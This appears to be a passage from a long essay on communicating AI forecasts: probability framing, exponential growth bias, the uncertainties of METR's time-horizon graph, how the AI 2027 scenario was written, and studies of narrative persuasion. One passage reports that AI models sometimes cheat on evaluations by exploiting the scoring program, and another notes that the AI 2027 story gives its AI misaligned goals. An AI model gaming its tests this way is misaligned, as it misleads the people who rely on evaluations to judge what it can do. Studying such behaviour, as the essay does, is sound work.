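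Some of the shift towards 50% may have been reasonable. As Westwood and colleagues point out, many forecasters had put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning above 90% in 2016, so people had grounds to distrust high figures. Someone who thinks an AI forecaster's model may be wrong could reasonably discount its output too. But distrust does not explain why people expected a candidate to get 65% of the vote after reading that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning. They had confused how likely the candidate was to win with how big the win would be. A similar mistake with AI would be to read a high probability of AGI by some date as a forecast that AGI will be very dramatic, when it is only the probability that AGI will have arrived by then.

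In a second experiment, which tested behaviour, the researchers gave 1,171 people $15 each and put them in teams for five rounds of a voting game. Voting cost $1, and each person gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. People voted less when their team's chance of winning was further from 50%. A chance 20 points away reduced voting by 3.4%, and one 40 points away reduced it by 6.9%. People who were better with numbers reacted in much the same way as others. The effect also appeared in follow-up experiments that varied group size.

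The researchers detected no effect of the vote share on voting, but their estimate was imprecise and the vote shares in the game ranged only from 40% to 60%. The experiment is good evidence that a lopsided probability can make people feel that their contribution matters less. It cannot settle whether a high probability of takeoff would discourage people from supporting AI regulation, because it was a game with only a dollar at stake.

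How people are asked for a probability can matter even more than how they are given one. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely human extinction was. Their estimates were orders of magnitude lower when they answered with odds, such as "1 in 1 million", than when they answered with percentages. One probable reason is that few people think to write a percentage below 1. Someone who considers extinction a one-in-a-million event would have to write 0.0001%, and may well write 1% instead, which is ten thousand times higher.

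A poll in which the public puts the chance of extinction at a few per cent may therefore reveal little about how worried people are. Answers given as odds may not be their real opinion either, because a blank after "1 in" may lead people to write a very large number. Survey wording also shifts the dates experts forecast, but a gap of orders of magnitude between percentages and odds suggests that many members of the public have no stable probability in mind.

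### Growth that keeps doubling

People also tend to underestimate growth at a constant percentage rate, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of exponential growth*, gave people a short run of numbers, such as a pollution index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked them to continue it. Each number is roughly 2.7 times the one before, so after five more years the index would be about 22,000. In experiments like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of people to give less than a tenth of the correct answer. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

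The experiment had a correct answer because the growth was assumed to continue, but nobody knows whether AI progress will keep its present pace. A person who predicts slow progress may have misjudged the arithmetic, which is exponential growth bias, or may expect money, chips or ideas to run short. A low forecast alone does not show which explanation is right.

The arithmetic is easy to misjudge even for someone who accepts the trend. AI researchers often measure progress with a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, used estimates for the current doubling time of 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland). An older estimate based on a longer period was about 7 months. Two years of steady growth would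 give these results:

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Horizon after two years | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 | 1,024 hours | about 26 |
| 4.5 months | 5.3 | about 645 hours | about 16 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | about 172 hours | about 4 |

A reader who thinks of the first case as "another 16 hours every four months" would expect 112 hours after two years, about a ninth of the right answer. The table also shows how sensitive the result is to the doubling time. Lifland's doubling time is only half a month longer than Kokotajlo's, but it lowers the two-year total by more than a third. Lengthening the doubling time from 4 months to 7 cuts the total to a sixth.

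Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, looked for wording that would reduce such mistakes. Most people drastically underestimated how many cases would be prevented by slowing an epidemic. They did better when growth was described by its doubling time instead of its rate. "Doubles every three days" and "grows by 26% a day" describe the same epidemic, but the doubling is obvious only in the first. The typical person answered correctly when asked how much time the measures would gain.

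METR and the AI Futures Project already report doubling times. Schonger and Sele's result suggests that both groups could also help readers by converting task lengths into waiting times. A 16-hour horizon has to double about seven times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. That takes 28 months if the horizon doubles every 4 months, 31 months if it doubles every 4.5, and 49 months if it doubles every 7. Many readers would probably find a wait of "two years or four" easier to think about than a horizon of "1,024 hours or 172" after two years.

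Waiting times also show which disagreements matter. Kokotajlo reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need at an 80% success rate from three years to one. At his own doubling time, this would bring the date forward by only about six months, even though dividing the requirement by three sounds like a huge change. A lasting change in the doubling time would shift the date far more.

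Graphs of fast growth usually have a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples. The distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100, and steady doubling appears as a straight line. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed Americans a graph of deaths on either a logarithmic or an ordinary scale and asked in which of two weeks more people had died. About 84% of those shown the ordinary scale answered correctly, compared with 41% of those shown the logarithmic one. The logarithmic group also made worse predictions.

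In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends on scatterplots. People underestimated exponential growth less when the scale was logarithmic. A logarithmic scale turns exponential growth into a straight line, which is easier to extend than a steep curve, though this helps only if people read the scale correctly. On a graph of AI progress, a logarithmic scale may therefore help readers see where the trend is heading but make it harder to judge how far apart two models are.

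### METR's time-horizon graph

Many people have come across AI forecasting through a single graph of this kind, METR's plot of each leading AI model's time horizon against its release date. In The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani said that METR's evaluations had "escaped containment" from the Silicon Valley AI community and reached a broader audience. The newspaper wrote that it was only a slight exaggeration to say the graph was holding up the world's stock market.

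To place a model on the graph, METR first has people with suitable skills attempt many tasks, mostly in programming. It generally defines a task's length as the average time of the successful attempts. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

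The hours on the graph measure how long tasks take people, not how long the AI can run without help. The AI may finish a task much faster than a person would. An AI with a 12-hour horizon fails about half of the test tasks that take a person 12 hours, and some shorter ones too, so it can't do everything a person can do in that time.

The horizon is much shorter at a higher success rate. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, it was at least 16 hours at 50% but about 4 hours at 80%. A business might want to know the horizon at 99%, but METR (2026) said it could not give one because it would need about 300 very different tasks in every range of lengths, almost all of them free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect AI could score only 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

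The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) described people using the graph to argue that AGI was close, that the apocalypse was near, or that AI could replace whole departments. It pointed out that the graph doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace or how likely an AI takeover is. It also quoted an MIT Technology Review article that called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI".

Nathan Witkin went further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. A computer can score all of METR's tasks automatically, the AI never has to work with or compete against anyone, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges all of these differences from real work, and they are good reasons not to use the graph as a forecast for the whole economy. They matter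 less for predicting when AI will take over coding, where Kokotajlo and colleagues considered the METR trend the best single piece of evidence, despite its flaws.

METR warns that very long horizons are hard to interpret, which is more of a problem for takeoff forecasts. All of its tasks are self-contained, whereas people who work on something for months usually have to work with others. An AI with a horizon of 1,024 hours might therefore complete a self-contained programming job that would take one person half a year, and still be unable to do half a year of an ordinary employee's work.

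### How precise the graph is

The uncertainty around a point on the graph can be very large, even though the point looks like an exact measurement. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, which is about 15 months of growth if horizons double every four months. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show its limit. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical accident.

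Trends are more reliable than individual points. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between human testers could make them 2.3 times too long or too short, but it would shift every model's horizon by the same factor and leave the slope of the trend unchanged. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with those for the easy tasks. ErnestScribbler could not rule this out.

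Equal distances on the graph also may not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. For the AIs, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Beyond that range, difficulty rose steadily again. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the graph. If a model progresses rapidly from 2 minutes to 30, that is weaker evidence than it appears about how fast later models will progress.

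Another difficulty is that an AI can sometimes cheat, passing a test by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR gave three different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts that involved cheating. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of one length, succeeding honestly in 40, cheating in 20 and failing in 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if those attempts are left out. Its horizon could therefore be shorter than those tasks, longer than them or exactly the same length. Readers of a headline that gave only one of these results would not know how cheating had been scored.

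METR has tried to make its tests more like real work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR results in November 2026. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Deciding what is worth testing is close to research taste, which the AI Futures Project's takeoff model depends on after coding is automated. The result is therefore a reason not to assume that rapid progress in coding will carry over directly to the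 later stages of takeoff.

### Naam's comparison with real work

On the day METR published its update, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the graph and the forecasts based on it greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He used figures that Google and OpenAI had published about AI agents inside their own companies. Google's agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes, and OpenAI's did so on tasks that would take about 16 minutes. Naam had adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for tasks that may have been ambiguous or impossible and tools that may have failed.

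Naam compared these times with horizons estimated from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. The estimates were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. The task lengths in the original *AI 2027* forecast were more than 100 times too long by this standard.

The 33-fold gap partly reflects different definitions. It is the ratio between 16 minutes and an estimate of about nine hours, which METR never measured directly. METR's times are also for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times as fast. A full tenfold correction would shrink the gap with OpenAI to about threefold, or seven months of progress at a four-month doubling time. The gap with *AI 2027* would still be more than tenfold.

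A constant gap would delay the forecasts without changing the trend. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings, or little more than two years at the fast rate, so his argument about growth matters more. He found that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If that continued, performance on real work would fall further behind the graph, and correcting the starting point would not be enough to fix the forecasts.

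Other figures from the same company fit the fast trend better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. By October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so at that lower standard of success, the length of task they could manage more than doubled in seven months.

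These figures show that the horizon can grow at different rates at 50% and 80% success, even within one company. They do not refute Naam, because they cover a longer period and a lower success rate, and the tasks that researchers gave the agents may have changed. An average across different kinds of work is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models.

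Which success rate matters depends on what a reader wants to know. The 80% horizon, or a stricter one, is more relevant to whether a company could leave AI to work unsupervised. But a researcher who can check results quickly and discard failures may benefit greatly from an agent that succeeds half the time, so AI could speed up research considerably while its 80% horizon was still measured in minutes.

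There is some evidence that this is happening, although Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling part. Naam reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal index of AI capabilities rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that research done with AI's help probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration, and left open how much was due to AI.

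## How AI 2027 turned forecasts into a story

A story spares readers the percentiles and growth curves, but its writers have to choose one year, one leading company, one American president and one set of goals for the AI, even where the forecast left these open. The *AI 2027* team has explained how it made these choices. It worked on the story and the forecasting models side by side, and only some of the models determined what happens in the story.

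### Drafting and redrafting

Eli Lifland told AXRP that he wrote the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo and colleagues say on the scenario's website that they wrote the period up to mid-2025, then each later period until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it and did it again. In Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), Kokotajlo dated the draft that became *AI 2027* to December 2024, about four months before publication.

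When the writers got to 2027 in the scenario, they stopped to run war games, in which people play governments and companies and decide what each would do next. The project used about 25 of these games. In one, the players had their superhuman AIs build a reliable lie detector. American and Chinese leaders could then question each other's cabinets every day about cheating on a treaty, so they could trust a treaty that would otherwise have been worthless. The president also used the machine to test the loyalty of his own people. Some of them failed, and a coup and a countercoup followed. Kokotajlo said the team hadn't been thinking about lie detectors until that game. They considered turning one of the games into the scenario, but only took ideas from the games.

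The politics was mostly guesswork. In an early draft, California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, became law. The real bill did not, so the published story has no meaningful regulation. The team asked congressional staffers and think-tank researchers what they expected from the 2028 presidential election, found that nobody knew, and went with the best guess, a win for J.D. Vance. Kokotajlo told Sun not to read too much into it. But the narrative presents Vance's victory as flatly as the size of a data centre, though the data centre figure rests on a separate forecast.

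More than 100 people commented on the draft at the end of December 2024. Scott Alexander, who had also rewritten earlier drafts, then rewrote it to make it flow. He had been volunteering part-time since October, according to Astral Codex Ten. Lifland thinks the rewrites probably contributed a great deal to the scenario's success, although Alexander spent far less time on the project than the others.

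Kokotajlo has responded to people who call *AI 2027* science fiction by saying that Alexander changed the style and not the events. He said the team chose the events as its best guess, whereas most novelists choose theirs to entertain or to make a point. The aims do differ, but the style still isn't neutral, because whoever rewrites a text also decides which events get a vivid scene and which get half a sentence.

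### Numbers beside the text

The website shows many of the numbers next to the story, in a side panel that updates as the reader scrolls. When the story reaches late 2026, for example, the panel shows the fictional company OpenBrain with $35 billion in annual revenue and AI using 2.5% of American power capacity. Expandable boxes explain the reasoning, and the five supplements explain it in more detail.

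AI 2027 turns other numbers into images. In January 2027, OpenBrain improves its algorithms three times as fast with AI as it would without it, which the story depicts as every researcher managing a team of AIs. The story's wording can be less precise than its figures. It says OpenBrain's new data centres can train a model with "a thousand times" the computation of GPT-4, but the figures it gives for the two models differ by a factor of 500.

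AI 2027 warns in one of its boxes that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, because until then it could mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

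A reader who doesn't open the box could easily get the opposite impression, because the story is most detailed where the forecast is least certain. The chapters on 2025 and 2026 each cover several months, while those on 2027 cover one month each. The change of pace is reasonable, since more happens per month once AI speeds up research.

### Which forecasts shaped the plot

Kokotajlo and Lifland later tried to reconstruct, partly from memory, how each supplement had affected the story.

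| Supplement | Effect on the story |
|---|---|
| Computing power | Direct. The team made a first version in early 2024 and copied the results into the scenario |
| AI goals | Direct. The team listed possible goals and gave the story's AI the ones it thought most likely |
| Security | Partial. It supported the plot's theft of an AI model by China and informed decisions about cyberattacks |
| Takeoff | Partial. It determined which milestones appear, their spacing, and how much AI speeds up research at each one. An early version may also have changed the overall speed, but the two men weren't sure |
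| Timelines | Mostly a check. A crude forerunner influenced the choice of 2027, but the published model came later |

Lifland said the team could change the computing figures in a finished draft without disturbing much else, but moving AGI to 2028 or 2029, or making takeoff twice as slow, would have meant rewriting a large part of the story. The timelines and takeoff supplements therefore mainly explained the team's reasoning. Kokotajlo added that the team would have rewritten the story if the timelines model had convinced them that 2027 was implausible.

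The supplements, including the timelines model that appeared to justify the date in the title, also received much less scrutiny than the story. Lifland estimated that the timelines model took about 5% as much work as the scenario. The team sent the model's write-up to everyone who received the later drafts, but he thought almost none of them had looked at it. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch reviewed it, but mainly to supply their own values for its inputs, and the team didn't specifically ask them whether the model made sense.

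### The year and the title

The year 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when drafting began, though he later moved it to 2028. His reasons in early 2024 were fairly informal. He thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, that companies had hardly begun to train it for those, and that a few more orders of magnitude of such training might be enough. He also couldn't find a benchmark on which AI, if the trend continued, would reach the top score later than 2027. METR had not yet published its time-horizon trend.

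Lifland, whose own median was later, has defended using Kokotajlo's year. The scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, and Lifland preferred giving one person the final say to writing by committee. He considers any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles acceptable, provided the authors are open about which one they picked. The year 2027 probably fell within that range, but the team did less well on openness. A footnote on the site mentioned from the start that Kokotajlo's median was later than 2027, but it was easy to miss, and the team took seven months to add a more prominent note to the main text.

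Some critics thought a later year would have been more prudent, since people will mock the forecasters if 2027 passes uneventfully and may then ignore the real danger. A defender replied that the public should hear about a serious risk that could arrive very soon, even if it will probably arrive later. Both arguments are reasonable. The early date draws attention in 2025, while any damage to the forecasters' credibility would come in 2028.

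The team chose the title by survey. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 post *What 2026 looks like*. His second was "Crunchtime 2027" and his third was "What Superintelligence Looks Like". By then, discussions had convinced him that the title should be short and include "27". He now thinks that only his third choice would have been better than *AI 2027*. The proposed web address for that option, superintelligence2027.com, also included the year.

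Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the danger of superintelligence, thought the title "AI 2027" was a mistake. He believed it sacrificed credibility in 2027 for a short-term gain, partly at the expense of others working on the problem. He hadn't said so before publication because he didn't expect it to make a difference. Kokotajlo replied that speaking up probably would have, since the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and wasn't strongly attached to the name. Yudkowsky conceded that he might have been wrong to stay silent.

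One defender of the title argued that no alternative would have attracted as much attention. That is plausible but untestable, and what made the title catchy also made people treat the year as a deadline. Another argued that the number hardly matters, because few people will complain about the title if AI looks transformative by the end of 2027, and "AI 2029" would not have saved the authors' reputation if AI looks ordinary. This argument overlooks the outcomes in between, such as AI that is advancing quickly but isn't yet superhuman, where a two-year difference in the title could matter quite a lot.

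Another commenter pointed out that the title "What Superintelligence Looks Like" didn't fit the scenario well, because only about seven paragraphs describe superintelligence and most of the rest is about how and when it arrives.

### Detail against probability

Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its chosen level of detail. Plausibility and detail conflict, because every added detail is another chance to be wrong. If a story makes 20 claims, and each has a 90% chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all 20 are right is only 12%. With 50 such claims, it is about 0.5%. *AI 2027* makes far more than 50 claims, and many are much less than 90% likely. Kokotajlo agreed that the chance of exactly this story coming true is extremely small.

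The team tried to write what they considered most likely for the largest points, such as when AGI arrives, whether the AI is misaligned and how far the government gets involved. For smaller details, they often picked one unlikely option from many. For example, their AI ends up wanting things that help with almost any aim, such as knowledge and resources. Lifland recalled that the team gave this outcome perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. Leaving the AI's goals unspecified would have given critics nothing definite to disagree with.

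A writer who chooses the most likely event at every step will also leave out events that are unlikely in any given month. Lifland gave the example of something very strange that has a 3% chance of happening each month. The best guess for every month is that it won't happen, so it never enters the story.

The effect is large when several kinds of upheaval are possible. Suppose there are five unrelated kinds, each with a 3% chance of happening in any month. The chance of a month without any of them is 86%, so a writer who picks the most likely outcome month by month will describe three years without an upheaval. That history is more likely than any other single history, but its probability is only about 1 in 240. On average, three years would contain five or six upheavals.

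Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, praised *AI 2027* overall but found its scenario unrealistically smooth. He compared it to the way people plan a building project, imagining each step going normally and then finishing late. In reality there might be tariffs on chips, a war over Taiwan or a criminal chief executive. Harms also thought that surprises could delay AI by much more than they could speed it up, so a story that leaves them out will tend to be fast. He predicted that people would look back on *AI 2027* as too fast for this reason.

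His point about smoothness is right, and Lifland largely accepts it. Lifland said the team had tried to avoid a future that was too normal, but probably should have included more crazy events. The point explains the 2027 date less well. The team started from Kokotajlo's median, which should already have allowed for delays, rather than adding up a series of smooth steps. The story became faster than his median only when he changed his mind.

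A writer could avoid the problem by choosing the upheavals at random, as a Monte Carlo simulation does. The war games introduced some of this unpredictability, since nobody controlled what the players would do. But a randomly chosen disaster looks arbitrary in a story, and Lifland noted that critics could single out one bizarre event and correctly say that it will almost certainly not happen.

### Two endings

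The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first and then a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point, partly to avoid looking too certain of disaster. For a while they tried to find a good ending that would still work if solving alignment took longer than two or three months. Lifland said they couldn't write one that seemed realistic, because it required too much of the governments involved. They settled for an ending in which a short pause happens to be enough.

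Kokotajlo sees adding branches as the main way to counter the illusion of certainty. He told Sun that people who can see a tree of scenarios won't mistake one of them for the future. At the time, he was planning two more branches. The team had also held a contest for outside scenarios, but it drew only about 15 entries, mostly poor ones. The group's recommendations eventually appeared as a separate scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*.

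The two endings show that the outcome is open, but they don't convey the uncertainty about dates. Both follow the same fast timeline until late 2027, when AI is already superhuman at research. A branch in which progress stalled in 2026 would have shown what the forecasters believed about timing much better. The fork also has no probabilities attached, so readers may assume that the branches are equally likely. The authors thought the race ending more likely, and Harms considered it the only realistic one.

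### A curve that always reaches infinity

The closest examination of the timelines model was *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a pseudonymous computational physicist. After going through the model's code and write-up, titotal concluded that its basic structure was highly questionable and had very little empirical support.

Criticism focused mainly on one of the curves that the model used to extend AI's time horizon. In a little under half of the simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so the first took 4.5 months and the second about 4.1. As with the ever-shorter doublings in the takeoff model, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, in this case 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months, after which the time horizon is infinite.

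titotal pointed out that this happens regardless of how capable AI is at the start. The consequences are easy to calculate. Lifland required a superhuman coder to handle tasks that take a person ten years, or 20,000 working hours. The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. The table compares this with a start a thousand times lower, and leaves out the model's other components, such as the speed-up from AI's help with research.

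| | Time to reach ten years from 15 minutes | Time to reach ten years from 0.9 seconds | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 73 months | 118 months | 45 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 37 months | 42 months | 5 months |

Starting with an AI a thousand times less capable moves the predicted date almost four years later if every doubling takes the same time, but only five months later if each doubling is faster than the last. A Reddit user ran a more extreme test on the actual code, lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, though the median was 2035.

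The original model also used the same 10% in every simulation. Few inputs affected the result more, so the model's spread of dates left out an important source of uncertainty. The model fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes too, despite the wide error bars on METR's measurements.

titotal found the arguments for this curve weak. One was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. But if older models waited seven months and newer ones only one, then release dates make progress look faster than it was, so the argument points the other way. Another was that going from week-long to year-long tasks might be about half as hard as going from an hour to a week, because it requires fewer new skills. titotal doubted this. An amateur can often get through a week's job by following tutorials, while a year's job usually needs someone with years of experience, and AI has far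 fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

In a later exchange, titotal asked what would drive the last part of the curve. In the model, AI goes from doing tasks that would take a person 1,000 working years to tasks that would take 10,000 in about five weeks. Computing power, data and staff would hardly change in that time, and a different part of the model accounts for the speed-up from AI doing research.

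### What the authors conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They dropped the argument about release dates, and agreed that a graph they had shared on social media didn't closely represent a typical run in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. They also promised to explain more clearly that even the "exponential" runs speed up once AI helps with research, and that they had fitted a curve to the data for one benchmark and then adjusted the forecast by judgement.

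Lifland had revised the model on 8 June 2025, eleven days before titotal's post appeared. The revision let the 10% figure vary and moved the medians for the superhuman coder from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. The revised model still gave roughly a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not at first expect the criticism to change their overall median significantly, but Lifland later amended this to say that it might.

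They rejected the demand for much stronger empirical support. Nobody has data on how AI progresses once it automates research, so any model that includes this has to rely on judgement, and they considered their model the least bad one available. They also defended the idea behind the curve. Lifland argues that AI will eventually beat the best humans at tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so he concludes that the doublings must get faster at some point.

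The argument is fairly persuasive if AI does eventually reach that level, but it gives no date. When AXRP's interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why the horizon should become infinite in 2027 rather than, say, 2053, Lifland called this perhaps the biggest limitation of the approach. Lifland can therefore be right that the curve eventually bends upwards even if, as titotal argued, nothing justified this particular bend.

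The newer model relies more heavily on faster-than-exponential growth, with Lifland raising its weight from 45% to about 90%. But he now allows a wide range for how strong the effect is, and he ties the trend to computing power and better algorithms instead of the calendar. To set the strength, he first wrote down how much harder he thought some jumps in task length were than others, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. This reduces the risk of choosing a number to get a particular date, though the number is still based on intuition.

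### How objective the supplements looked

titotal suspected that *AI 2027* spread so widely because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous. Alexander had promoted it in similar terms. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he wrote that the supplements turned the scenario from a "cool story" into a contribution to debate backed by research.

Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone built the website, compared the timelines supplement to a rough calculation in the middle of a blog post, there to check that the main idea isn't crazy. He wondered whether the project would have been better without supplements. Another participant in the discussion said that most people they had spoken to outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn that the models had not generated the story. Kokotajlo thought it went too far to say that they had not, since some supplements had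 fed directly into the plot. He found Habryka's account closer to the truth, but still too dismissive.

The date didn't come from the published timelines model, so the faults the critique found in the model don't show that the date was wrong. They do make the model a weaker check on the date. One of its two main curves would have indicated an early date for almost any starting point, so it could hardly have contradicted the forecast. The model still had some value as a check, because the modelling helped persuade Kokotajlo to push his own median back by a year.

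Other readers thought titotal's standards were too strict. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the substance of the critique but thought titotal sometimes went too far in demanding that calculations match past data. He also objected to the word "bad" in the critique's title. *The practical value of flawed models* accepted much of the technical criticism but still defended using imperfect models. Its author had found the accelerating curve suspicious enough to set its probability to about zero when trying out the code. Lifland estimated that someone who does this but accepts the rest of the model should still put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 above 10%.

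Lifland thought the front page was careful because it described the scenario as a best guess "informed by" trends, war games and feedback. He accepted that the timelines supplement did not prominently state how much it depended on intuitive estimates. But it did show three forecasts side by side, and he hoped readers would infer from their differences that the inputs mattered. He hesitated to add an explicit disclaimer because people unused to this kind of forecasting might then dismiss it as useless. He admitted that this could be motivated reasoning, and that the same omission by earlier forecasters had frustrated him.

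## How stories change belief, memory and judgements of likelihood

Readers who skip the supplements to *AI 2027* know its forecast only as a story. Psychologists and economists have measured how stories affect beliefs, using accounts of a murder, a bad restaurant and an election that had not happened yet. None of the experiments in this section used a forecast of AI takeoff, so applying their results to takeoff scenarios is an inference.

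### Absorbed readers

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story, in which the reader pictures the events, cares about the characters and stops noticing their surroundings. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) measured it by asking readers to rate 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", on a seven-point scale. Total scores could range from 15 to 105.

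In the main test story, which was true, a college student takes her little sister Katie to a shopping mall, where a psychiatric patient stabs Katie to death. A reader could easily conclude that malls are dangerous and that psychiatric patients need more supervision, though the text argues for neither. Green and Brock gave the story to 97 students and compared the more absorbed half with the less absorbed half. The more absorbed students thought stabbings were more common and were keener to restrict psychiatric patients. Both differences were modest, at about 0.4 standard deviations, so the two groups' answers still overlapped heavily. In a repeat with 274 students, the difference on stabbings was about 0.3 standard deviations, and the difference on patients was too small to be statistically reliable.

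These are correlations, and people who already feared random violence may have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks earlier. The students' earlier beliefs did not predict how absorbed they became, but absorption predicted changes in their beliefs about psychiatric patients. In their last experiment, with 258 people and a different story, Green and Brock used reading instructions to make some readers less absorbed. Those readers' beliefs were less in line with the story afterwards, which is the best evidence in the paper that absorption itself helps persuade readers.

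Absorbed readers also seem to question a story less. When Green and Brock asked 69 students to circle anything in the murder story that rang false, the more absorbed half circled about 4 passages each and the others circled more than 10. The causation could also run the other way, since it's hard to stay absorbed while noticing mistakes. Either way, the result matters for a text like *AI 2027*, which contains dozens of assumptions that a careful reader ought to question.

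Telling readers that the story was fiction made little difference. Green and Brock presented the same text as a newspaper report, a magazine short story or a doctor's dream, and readers were about equally absorbed and held similar beliefs afterwards. About a third of readers in the largest of these comparisons couldn't correctly say afterwards whether the story was true, which weakens the test. Among those who did remember, the few differences didn't consistently favour fact or fiction. In the final experiment, Green and Brock made people show that they understood the label before reading, and it still generally had no effect.

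This result suggests that a disclaimer may not stop readers from taking a scenario as a forecast. But Green and Brock tested the effect of telling readers that a story was invented. They didn't test a disclaimer saying that events in a scenario happen faster than its writers expect, which is a different message.

The plot affected absorption more than the label did. In an alternative version of the murder story, about as long as the original, a clown blowing bubbles makes Katie giggle and nobody dies. Its average absorption score was 62, compared with 74 for the murder. An uneventful scenario, such as one in which AI progress slows in 2028 and companies write off some data centres, would therefore probably absorb fewer readers than one with stolen model weights and a secret vote, even though it could be just as likely.

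The murder of a child may also affect readers much more strongly than anything in a takeoff scenario. *AI 2027* is mostly about a company and its software, and has few characters for a reader to care about. In a review of later research, Green and Appel (2024) describe how absorption in a story varies with the reader, the text and the situation, and write that stories change people "at least temporarily".

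### What is left after a day

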